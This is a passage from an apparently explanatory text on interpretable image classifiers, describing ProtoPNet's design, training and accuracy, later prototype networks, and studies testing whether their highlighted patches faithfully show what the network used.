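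Refitting the same kind of model repeats its biases, so the next step is to fit another kind, such as a spline model alongside an EBM. If a jump appears only in the EBM, it needs an explanation from someone who knows the subject. When features overlap, dropping each in turn and refitting also helps show which other features' curves change to account for its effect.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, compare models more systematically by approximating the set of all additive step-function models whose loss is below a chosen limit. They calculate the lowest and highest importance each feature has in that set. A feature with a high minimum matters in every good model. The lender's second income column would have a minimum of zero, because a good model can do without it. Zhong and colleagues also sample models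 from the set to see whether a sudden jump appears in most of them or only in a few.

Every curve should have a plot of the data density beneath it. Chang and colleagues found that splines can continue a clear trend into regions with few cases, and sparse data also caused the Christchurch model's strange groundwater effect. For features that overlap, separate density plots are not enough. A dataset may include many applicants with low incomes and many with high tax returns but none with both, and a scatter plot of the two features shows this gap.

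The graph should show intervals, and its caption should explain what they cover. For a numerical outcome, the reproduction interval of Fang and colleagues estimates how far a curve might move if someone repeated the study. For a yes-or-no outcome, an EBM's error bounds show the spread between refitted models, and the caption should not present them as a 95% guarantee.

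## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by comparing parts with training images

Additive models don't suit raw pixels, so readable image classifiers compare images with known cases instead. *This Looks Like That*, by Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019.

Their main test used CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 30 training photographs per species. Similar species often differ only in a detail, such as a stripe on the wing. An earlier network by members of the same group compared whole images and needed an extra component to draw its prototypes. That component failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs. ProtoPNet compares parts instead, and takes the pictures of its prototypes directly from the training photographs.

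### From a photograph to a score

The first component is the backbone, a deep network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers. Chen and colleagues used standard backbones already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and added two small layers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels and holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. ProtoPNet makes all its comparisons in the space of these vectors, called the latent space.

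A prototype is a stored vector of the same length. Each species has ten, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species. For every prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to each of the 49 vectors, by adding up the squared differences between their numbers. It then converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The small positive number ε keeps the result finite when the two vectors are identical. The table shows the similarities for ε = 0.0001.

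| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.02 | 3.93 |
| 0.3 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The similarity is never negative, and it rises steeply when two vectors are almost the same. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. The prototype for that species' head has a similarity of 3.954 to the best-matching cell, compared with 1.447 for the head prototype of a close relative, Brewer's sparrow.

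The 49 similarities for one prototype form its activation map. The network keeps only the largest value, so a head can match wherever it appears in the picture. But a part that appears twice counts only once, and the score does not depend on whether the head is above the feet.

Finally, the network calculates a score for each species as a weighted sum of all 2,000 similarities. After training, a species' own ten prototypes have weights of around 1, and most other weights are close to zero. The softmax function converts the 200 scores into probabilities, so a species that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The contributions add up much as they do in an additive model, but they come from similarities computed by a deep network rather than from measurements such as income or age.

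### Training in three stages

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The final weights stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. Training minimises

loss = classification error + λ1 · cluster cost + λ2 · separation cost

where λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the two extra terms. The cluster cost takes, for each training image, the smallest squared distance between any of its 49 vectors and any prototype of its own species, and averages these distances over the images. Lowering it gives every image at least one part that closely matches its species. The separation cost does the same with the prototypes of all other species, but with a minus sign, so training pushes those prototypes away.

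If a sparrow photograph has a distance of 0.02 to its nearest own-species prototype and 0.3 to the nearest prototype of another species, it adds 0.02 to the cluster cost's average and −0.3 to the separation cost's. If the other species' prototype moved to a distance of 0.1, that −0.3 would rise to −0.1, increasing the loss. The separation cost thus favours features that belong to only one species. The cluster cost is low as long as each image has one good match, and neither cost requires a species' ten prototypes to differ from one another.

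After the first stage, the prototypes are learned lists of numbers that don't exactly match any part of a photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same species. About 30 photographs with 49 cells each give roughly 1,470 candidates. Each prototype then equals the vector of a real image part, which can be shown to a user.

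The third stage adjusts only the final weights. A penalty on the size of the weights that link a species to other species' prototypes pushes most of them to nearly zero. Without it, the network could score one species higher because the photograph lacks the features of another, and Chen and colleagues wanted explanations to rest mainly on features that are present. With the rest of the network frozen, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Researchers can repeat the three stages several times.

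### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes the prototypes, so it could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the correct species has a large enough lead. Under the theorem's conditions, the correct score falls by at most Δ and any other score rises by at most Δ, where

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

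Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far each prototype may move. At δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most 22% of its distance to the nearest vector in the image, so a prototype that closely matches the image can move very little.

The prediction is safe if the leading species scores at least 2Δ more than the runner-up. Because (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, Δ is always more than 6.93 with ten prototypes, so the lead must be more than 13.8 points. Under the softmax formula, this means the leading species' predicted probability must be over a million times the runner-up's. The theorem also assumes that the weights for other species' prototypes are zero, although they are −0.5 at the first projection.

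In practice, projection can leave accuracy intact even when these conditions are far from met, but it can reduce accuracy when prototypes lie far from any real image part. One later design, described below, lost no accuracy at this step. Another, ProtoPFormer, omits projection because this step lowered its accuracy.

The theorem concerns only whether projection changes the model's predictions. It doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise the stored part or see two parts with similar vectors as alike.

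### Cutting out the patch that users see

A prototype is a vector, so the software has to choose which pixels to display for it. It runs the source photograph through the network again and calculates the prototype's activation map. It then enlarges the 7 by 7 map to the photograph's size by interpolating between cells. The displayed patch is the smallest rectangle containing every pixel whose value is in the top 5% of the enlarged map.

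In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so the rectangle covers at least the area of about two and a half grid cells. The same enlarged map, drawn over a new photograph, is the heat map that shows where the prototype matched. This procedure assumes that a vector's position in the grid shows where its information came from. Other researchers later tested that assumption.

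### The explanation for a red-bellied woodpecker

Chen and colleagues show a complete explanation for a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Each prototype of that species has its own row. The row shows the new photograph with a box around the best-matching part, the stored patch and the training photograph it came from, the activation map, the similarity and the weight. One prototype is a woodpecker's head, which matches the new bird's head with a similarity of 6.499. Another is a wing, with a similarity of 4.392. If both weights were 1, the two parts would add 10.891 points to the species' score.

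The remaining prototypes add their points, and the network repeats the calculation for every other species. The red-bellied woodpecker, the correct answer, gets the highest total. A reader who disagrees with the result can see which matches added the most points. Close matches score so highly that the head alone adds more points than four matches at a squared distance of 0.3 would combined.

A saliency map could also have marked the head and the wing, but it would not have shown the stored examples they matched. ProtoPNet's explanation does not show whether the two heads matched because of their colour, shape or something else.

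Chen and colleagues also found the training and test patches closest to individual prototypes. The patches closest to one prototype all showed the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another showed the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Some prototypes matched patches from many species, usually pieces of background, and the software can remove these prototypes automatically.

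### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues trained each backbone with and without the prototype layer on photographs cropped to the bird. The table shows the percentage of test photographs that each model classified correctly.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
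| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

The prototype layer made the two oldest backbones more accurate and the other four less accurate. Chen and colleagues call the results comparable because no backbone lost more than 3.5 points. But a drop from 81.5% to 78.0% means about 19% more mistakes, which would matter in a hospital.

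Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time on cropped photographs. Combining three ordinary networks would probably also have raised their accuracy, but the paper doesn't report that comparison, so the 84.8% doesn't show that a network can be made readable without losing accuracy.

Cropping the photographs also raised accuracy. On full photographs, the VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 versions scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, four to six points lower than on cropped ones, and the three combined reached 80.8%. On Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPNet came within 3 points of the ordinary networks, and three versions combined reached 91.4%.

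Combining networks keeps the form of the explanation but makes it longer. Three networks have 6,000 prototypes instead of 2,000, or 30 per species instead of ten. A reader has to go through 30 rows to see why the woodpecker got its score, and consider all 6,000 prototypes to see why it scored higher than every other species.

### Sharing prototypes between species

ProtoPNet gives each species its own prototypes and pushes those of different species apart, so it may store nearly the same feature, such as yellow feathers, many times. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, November 2020) proposed merging such prototypes after training. It treats two prototypes as similar if both respond with similar strength to the same training images, even when their vectors are far apart. In one case, it merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into one representing a belly brighter than the wings.

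With a ResNet-34 backbone, merging 2,000 prototypes down to 400 gave an accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with only 400 from the start. The merged model was still more than four points less accurate than the original ProtoPNet.

A year later, the same group avoided most of this loss with ProtoPool, which learns during training which species should share which prototypes. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives each species ten slots, filled from a shared pool of 202 prototypes. Each slot starts as a nearly even mixture of the whole pool, and training gradually concentrates it on a single prototype. A penalty discourages a species from using the same prototype twice. On average, a prototype can serve about ten species.

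ProtoPool also scores matches differently. It subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches the whole sky scores low. With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes. The reader has far fewer stored patches to learn, although each species' explanation still has up to ten rows.

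### Prototypes in a decision tree

ProtoTree also shortens the explanation of a single prediction. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) place one prototype at each branching point of a decision tree. The network finds the image part closest to that prototype, at distance d, and sends the image to the right with probability e^(−d). A distance of 0.1 gives a 90% probability of going right, and a distance of 2 gives 14%. During training, every image follows all the branches to some degree, as in NODE-GAM's trees.

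A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes. After training, the software removes branches that end in nearly uniform guesses, which leaves about 202. Each remaining prototype then takes the value of its nearest training patch. This replacement hardly changes accuracy (82.19% before, 82.20% after) because the prototypes already lie almost exactly on real patches.

The finished tree can also send each image down a single path of at most nine prototypes, and about eight on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. The path for a scarlet tanager, for example, runs through prototypes for a red chest and a black wing, which match the image, and one for a black stripe near the eye, which doesn't.

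Nauta and colleagues report that ProtoTree beat ProtoPNet by three points, 82.2% to 79.2%. But ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 backbone trained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs, while ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. ProtoPool gained 5.2 points when Rymarczyk and colleagues made the same change of backbone, so the better backbone could account for ProtoTree's entire lead.

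Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree's short path can identify a sparrow mainly by its lack of red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which many other birds also lack. A readable tree can also reveal a misleading pattern the model has learned, as the asthma curve did for the pneumonia model. One branch separated gray catbirds from black terns by checking for a green leaf, because most terns in the training photographs had sky or water behind them.

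### Movable parts on a vision transformer

ProtoPNet's backbones are convolutional networks, which build up features by repeatedly combining neighbouring parts of an image. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares and update each square's vector using information from all the others. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which adapts ProtoPNet's design to vision transformers. Its co-authors include Rudin and Chaofan Chen, the ProtoPNet paper's first author.

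Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four smaller vectors. The network finds the closest match between any of these vectors and any square of the image. It then matches one of the remaining vectors to a square adjacent to the last one, and repeats this until all the vectors are matched. The vectors can therefore follow a wing that is folded in one photograph and spread in another. Training removes vectors that don't resemble the rest of their prototype. The display shows a small box for each remaining vector instead of ProtoPNet's single rectangle, and doesn't need an enlarged map.

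ProtoViT keeps the projection step that ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer version, left out. Ma and colleagues argue that without projection, the nearest training patch could be arbitrarily far from the vector the network uses, so showing that patch would explain little.

Ma and colleagues tried ProtoViT with three backbones, and it was more accurate than the plain transformer with all of them. With the most accurate backbone, ProtoViT scored 85.8% on birds and 92.4% on cars, compared with 84.0% and 90.2% for the plain transformer. They took the plain transformers' figures from the ProtoPFormer paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. They concede that a transformer's vector for one square may contain information from elsewhere in the image, but add that deep convolutional networks have the same problem.

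### Several prototypes for one wing

A species with ten prototypes may not have ten different ones. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet that used six of a species' ten prototypes for nearly identical wing patterns. An explanation with six such rows seems to give six pieces of evidence, but a person would count them as one. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten prototypes were on the background.

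Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, trace this to ordinary classifier training. After long enough training, the feature vectors of a class tend to move towards their average, an effect called neural collapse. Prototypes that follow these vectors then end up in the same place. Jia and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is too strong for networks like those Chen and colleagues trained, where one woodpecker prototype was a head and another a wing. But neural collapse explains why adding prototypes doesn't by itself produce more variety.

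Earlier designs added a penalty for similar prototypes, but the classification error can outweigh it. Jia and colleagues instead require the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to each other and to have length 1, so no two can be identical. They restore this condition after every training step. Each prototype also has a weight that training can reduce to exactly zero, so a class keeps only the useful ones. Most bird images had three active prototypes, and most car images had four.

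With the ResNet-50 backbone trained on plants and animals, this network classified 88.4% of the birds correctly. The plain backbone reached 85.1%, ProtoPNet 84.0% and the best black box in the comparison 89.2%. Without the perpendicular condition, the network's accuracy fell to 85.2%.

Perpendicular prototypes can still respond to the same part of an image, because a vector halfway between two perpendicular directions matches both equally well. Jia and colleagues therefore add two further penalties, one on activation maps that spread over the image and one on maps that overlap. Unlike ProtoPNet, their network doesn't require a prototype to equal the vector of a training patch. The patch it displays for each prototype is an example, chosen because it responds most strongly.

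Lin and Wright use attention heads to vary the prototypes. Each head combines information from across the image differently, and each of a species' ten prototypes is tied to a different one of the ten heads. They also train the network to avoid matches on the background, which requires an outline of the bird in each training image. Their diversity score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when prototypes overlap or crowd onto a few body parts. The score was 0.152 for ProtoPNet, 0.277 with the separate heads, and 0.427 with the background training added, so the background training accounted for more than half of the improvement.

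Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.7%. But Chen and colleagues had reported 80.1% for ProtoPNet with the same backbone, so much of this gain may come from a weak baseline.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026) goes further by fixing the prototypes before training. Each class gets a set of perpendicular directions, and the backbone learns to produce vectors that line up with them. At each location, the directions share a fixed total of activation, which discourages several of them from responding to the same spot. The network trains in a single stage, with an ordinary classification loss and no projection, which makes training much simpler. But without projection, the explanation only marks the parts of the new photograph that counted and has no stored training patch to compare them with.

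### Prototypes in a language model

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, February 2026) applied prototypes to language models, which predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Standard language models use self-attention, in which each position draws directly on the earlier ones. The Prototype Transformer instead passes information through 32 channels in each layer, each with its own prototype. Information from each word is added to the channels whose prototypes the word resembles, and later words receive information from the channels in a similar way.

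Yordanov and colleagues found that some channels came to represent concepts a person can name, such as "woman", and that altering individual channels could change the model's behaviour. These prototypes are trained vectors that never take the value of a real example, so a person has to work out what each one means from the words that activate it. This is closer to post-hoc analysis than to looking at ProtoPNet's stored patches.

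The readable channels also made predictions worse. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In the largest test, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a self-attention model of similar size. All the models in the test were tiny by current standards.

### Why post-hoc methods remain more common

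In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks from leading journals and conferences and concluded that these networks have not yet become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation. Forty-two of the papers dealt with images, mostly with telling similar birds or cars apart. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and then fell, which Elhadri and colleagues think may be partly because the remaining problems are hard.

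Some researchers see the prototypes as the main problem because they are often too numerous, repetitive or hard to interpret. A network trained again on the same data can also learn different prototypes, just as additive models can learn different curves. Training has several stages and many settings to choose, and researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of the explanations. Few have tested the explanations with experts on real tasks.

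Elhadri and colleagues also list weaker predictions among the obstacles. That is no longer clearly true on the bird photographs, where ProtoViT and the network of Jia and colleagues both beat their own backbones. Post-hoc methods still have the advantage of working on classifiers already in use.

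## Do the highlighted patches show what a prototype network used?

ProtoPNet calculates its prediction from similarities to its prototypes, and the software draws the pictures of matching patches only afterwards. It enlarges the activation map and treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it. In the convolutional backbones that ProtoPNet and most of its successors use, a cell can depend on far more of the image.

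### How much of the photograph reaches one cell

The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can influence its feature vector. A typical convolutional layer calculates each new value from a 3 by 3 block of the layer before. After one such layer, a value depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and each further layer widens the field by 2 pixels while the grid stays at full size. The field grows faster once the network shrinks the grid. When the network has reduced 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so one more layer widens the field by 64 pixels.

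Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated the average receptive field of the backbones in earlier prototype networks. For most of them it was 100% of the image, and the smallest, for VGG-19, was about 70%. ProtoPNet's box surrounds only the highest 5% of values in the enlarged map. ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

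The design doesn't force a cell to depend mainly on the pixels beneath it. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a two-layer network. Each layer shifts every value one position down and one to the right, and the second layer also keeps only every other position. If only the top-left pixel of a 3 by 3 image is lit, the signal ends up in the bottom-right cell of a 2 by 2 grid. Enlarging that grid to the size of the image highlights the bottom right, where every pixel is blank.

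Nobody would train such a network, so the proof shows only that the enlarged map isn't guaranteed to be accurate. In real backbones, pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually influence a cell much more than pixels at its edge. A cell whose receptive field covers the whole image may therefore still depend mostly on a small area, roughly where the enlarged map shows it. Experiments are needed to measure how far off the patches are.

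### A yellow square on a stop sign

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, trained a ProtoPNet on photographs of traffic signs after adding a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training data. The network came to rely on the square, recognising 100% of the test stop signs with it and 6.5% of those without it. If the highlighted patches were accurate, some of the ten stop-sign prototypes should have shown the square, and removing those prototypes should have stopped the network from relying on it.

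None of the enlarged maps clearly marked the square, though two came close. Without those two prototypes, accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6%. When the team retrained only the final weights, it rose again to 88.8%, while accuracy on signs without the square stayed at 38.2%. The other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square, although their maps barely showed it. In a second network, only half of the training stop signs had the square. Removing the two prototypes that seemed, from their maps, to rely on it did not change accuracy on signs with the square.

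Gautam and colleagues proposed replacing enlargement with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the backbone. PRP assigns the whole score to the best-matching cell, then divides it among the 128 numbers in the cell's vector, giving the largest shares to those closest to the prototype's numbers. It then works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a unit has a share of 4 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they receive 3, 1 and 0. At the end, every pixel has a share of the original score.

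In the second network, the PRP maps of all ten prototypes marked the yellow square to some degree. PRP also helped with horse photographs, some of which carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the enlarged map highlighted a corner that contained both grass and lettering, and the PRP map marked the lettering.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The stop signs show that enlargement can hide a fault. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how often it points to the wrong pixels, using ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the decision tree of prototypes. Their deletion test is a form of erasure:

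1. Find the cell that best matches a prototype and record the similarity.
2. Rank the pixels by how strongly the map highlights them.
3. Black out the top 0.1% of pixels, then 0.2%, and so on up to 2%.
4. After each deletion, recalculate the similarity at the same cell and divide it by the original value.

The score is the average of these ratios. A score near 1 means the deleted pixels hardly mattered, and a lower score means the map highlighted pixels the network used. The test stops after deleting 2% of the image, about 1,000 pixels or one grid cell, because networks can behave unpredictably on heavily damaged images.

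The researchers compared enlargement with PRP, SmoothGrad and random maps. SmoothGrad calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would alter the similarity and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. In each table cell, the first number is for prototypes in their source photographs and the second is for matching patches in test photographs.

| Network and photographs | Enlargement | PRP | SmoothGrad | Random |
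|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.94 |

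For ProtoTree, the enlarged maps were barely better than random ones. Blacking out the pixels a user would see as the explanation left the similarity almost unchanged. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, enlargement did almost as well as the other methods and far better than chance. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, since a map is unlikely to miss a bird that fills the frame. On cars, ProtoPNet's enlarged maps did much worse for test photographs, scoring 0.88 against 0.94 for random maps. However, that ProtoPNet was weak. Its accuracy was only 71.4%, according to the longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), while other researchers have reached 88% with ProtoPNets trained on the same cars.

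PRP's score of 0.78 for ProtoTree on birds is the best in its row but still not good. When Xu-Darme and colleagues continued the deletions, they had to remove about 7% of the image before ProtoTree's similarity fell below a fifth of its original value. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, removing less than 2% was enough. ProtoTree's prototypes apparently depend on larger areas, perhaps because many species share each one. If so, even a well-placed small patch cannot show everything such a prototype depends on.

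### A bias that the model largely lacked

The bird photographs come with outlines of the birds, so the researchers could also check whether the patches showed bird or background. They counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels fell on the bird.

With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching test patches seemed to show background. With PRP, both figures dropped to 0.5%, or a single prototype in the first case. In one example, the enlarged patches suggest that ProtoTree was comparing branches in the images, while the other two methods show that it was also using the bird. A user who trusted the original display would have concluded that the model had a serious bias and might have discarded it. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 on cropped bird images, the difference was small, with 2.1% of prototypes seeming to show background under enlargement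 and 1.4% under PRP.

These results also cast doubt on the earlier finding that one branch of a ProtoTree separated catbirds from terns based on the presence of a green leaf. That finding relied on an enlarged map, so it needs to be repeated with another method before it can be trusted. But PRP does not fully rule out that ProtoTree uses the background. The background test covers only the 2% of pixels that PRP ranks highest, and the deletion test shows that much of the similarity comes from other pixels.

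### Changing the pixels outside the box

Deleting a patch tests whether the pixels inside it matter, but not whether the pixels outside it do. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They take the prototype that responds most strongly to a photograph and draw a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. An optimiser then alters the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps to lower the prototype's similarity score as far as it can. If all the evidence lay inside the box, the score would not change.

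The benchmark records how far the similarity falls, how far the box moves, and accuracy before and after the changes. Box movement is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that they don't have in common. The figures below are percentages for bird photographs, averaged over three training runs with a ResNet-34 backbone. TesNet is related to ProtoPNet but measures similarity by projecting an image part onto a prototype, rather than by the distance between them.

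| Network | Fall in similarity | Change in box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 81.6 | 75.8 |

The strength of ProtoPNet's best match fell by almost a quarter, even though no pixel inside the box changed. On average, 13.5 more prototypes from wrong species then matched more strongly than the prototype that had originally matched best. ProtoTree's accuracy fell the most, by 12.1 percentage points.

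The drops in similarity are hard to compare between networks. ProtoPNet's similarity falls steeply as soon as two vectors stop matching exactly. The same disturbance could look much smaller on TesNet's scale, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's similarity formula explains most of its advantage. Accuracy is fairer to compare, and TesNet did slightly worse than ProtoPool on that measure.

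The benchmark also tests a worst case, because its optimiser searches for the most damaging changes. Image classifiers in general are vulnerable to such attacks. A large fall therefore shows that pixels outside the box can change the match, but not that they contributed much to it in the original photograph. The deletion test is better evidence on that question because it removes the highlighted pixels without searching for the most damaging change.

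### Finding the patch with a post-hoc method

One response to these findings is to keep the trained network and change only how the highlighted patches are drawn. PRP does this, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) uses it for all three networks it assesses.

Wolf and colleagues list mathematical properties that a faithful map should have. For instance, the pixels' credits should add up to the quantity the map explains, and a pixel with no influence should get no credit. Enlarged maps break both rules. Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, satisfy them. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the explained quantity when that pixel joins a group of other pixels, taken over all possible groups, with a fixed baseline value replacing the missing pixels.

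Their method, ProtoPFaith, calculates these values for the distance between a prototype and the closest cell. It also drops ProtoPNet's logarithm, so each prototype's effect on a species' score is proportional to its distance. Calculating the values exactly would take far too long for a photograph, so ProtoPFaith approximates them, which still takes about 90 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

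To compare the maps, Wolf and colleagues took the photograph that had supplied each prototype, where the distance is zero, and removed the most important pixels one by one. On birds, the distance increased by an average of 0.0004 with the enlarged maps and 3.7 with ProtoPFaith. The ratio was more than 1,000 in every experiment, but it probably overstates the improvement. The top pixels of a smooth enlarged map are adjacent, and removing a few neighbouring pixels seldom changes much, whereas ProtoPFaith can pick out influential pixels anywhere. The comparison includes neither random maps nor PRP.

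ProtoPFaith's maps are also harder to read because they spread over most of the image, often including large areas of background, and leave no neat patch to cut out. Wolf and colleagues accept this in exchange for faithfulness and conclude that the prototypes actually depend on most of the photograph. *ProtoMask* (2025) is more cautious about a similarly scattered PRP map for ProtoPNet, leaving open whether PRP is imprecise or the prototype itself is spread out.

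Users have no direct way to tell when the estimate is wrong, which is a familiar problem with post-hoc explanation that prototype networks were supposed to avoid. Different methods can also disagree. Carmichael and colleagues ran a test that starts from random noise, restores the real pixels in the order that a map ranks them, and measures how quickly the similarity recovers, with higher scores being better. PRP scored 0.95 and enlargement 0.88 with a shortened ResNet-18, but PRP scored 0.34 and enlargement 0.42 with a shortened ResNet-50. PRP is therefore not always better, even though it won every comparison with enlargement in the deletion test.

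A prototype network with a PRP map still reveals more than an ordinary network with a saliency map, because its similarities and weights are exact and only the location of the match is an estimate. But a "this looks like that" explanation depends on showing the reader the correct patches of both the input image and the training image, and Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks with convolutional backbones are not currently self-explanatory.

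### Networks with smaller receptive fields

The other reply is to change the network so that the patch is correct by construction. PixPNet, designed by Carmichael and colleagues, cuts a standard backbone off at an earlier layer, before the receptive fields have grown to cover the image. An algorithm traces every connection back to the input to find the exact receptive field of each cell. The display then shows that whole region instead of an enlarged map. Pixels outside the region cannot affect the similarity at that cell, so an attack like the one in the benchmark could not weaken the match by altering them.

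The choice of layer involves a trade-off, because a very small field may not contain enough of the bird to identify it. These are PixPNet's results on full, uncropped bird photographs:

| Backbone | Average receptive field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut early | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16, cut early | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-13, cut later | 33.5 | 78.1 |
| VGG-16, cut later | 52.5 | 79.8 |
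| VGG-19, cut later | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| ResNeXt | 100 | 81.8 |

Reducing the receptive field from 100% of the image to 9.7%, roughly a square of 70 by 70 pixels, lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, which means about 35% more mistakes. Part of that loss may come from using a shallower and older backbone rather than from the smaller field. Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet improves interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, and several of its versions do match or beat the original ProtoPNet. But the most accurate version has a receptive field of 100%, so it guarantees only that the evidence is somewhere in the photograph. The versions with fields small enough to single out a head or a wing are less accurate.

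The comparison with other prototype networks may be slightly unfair to PixPNet, because the other networks' published accuracies may be a little too high. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's published code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, and that none of the extensions they examined sets aside separate photographs for this purpose. PixPNet does set aside separate photographs.

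Even with a small receptive field, the display doesn't show which pixels inside the region mattered. A square around a bird's head usually contains some sky or leaves, and the network may have used them. Finding out would again take a deletion test or a post-hoc map, though on a much smaller part of the image.

Sacha and colleagues keep the full backbone but change the training. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region hidden, and a penalty discourages differences between the two activation maps. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training photographs with grey or noise. Together, these changes reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity on birds from 23.7% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. The rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. On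 cars, however, the rectangles alone did not help, and the penalty was necessary.

The penalty makes this training take about 40% longer, which is a smaller drawback than PixPNet's loss of accuracy. But it only discourages the network from using distant pixels, whereas a small receptive field makes that impossible. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that attention in vision transformers carries evidence between distant parts of the image, so cutting the backbone short doesn't solve the problem for them.

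## The isolation test on vision transformers

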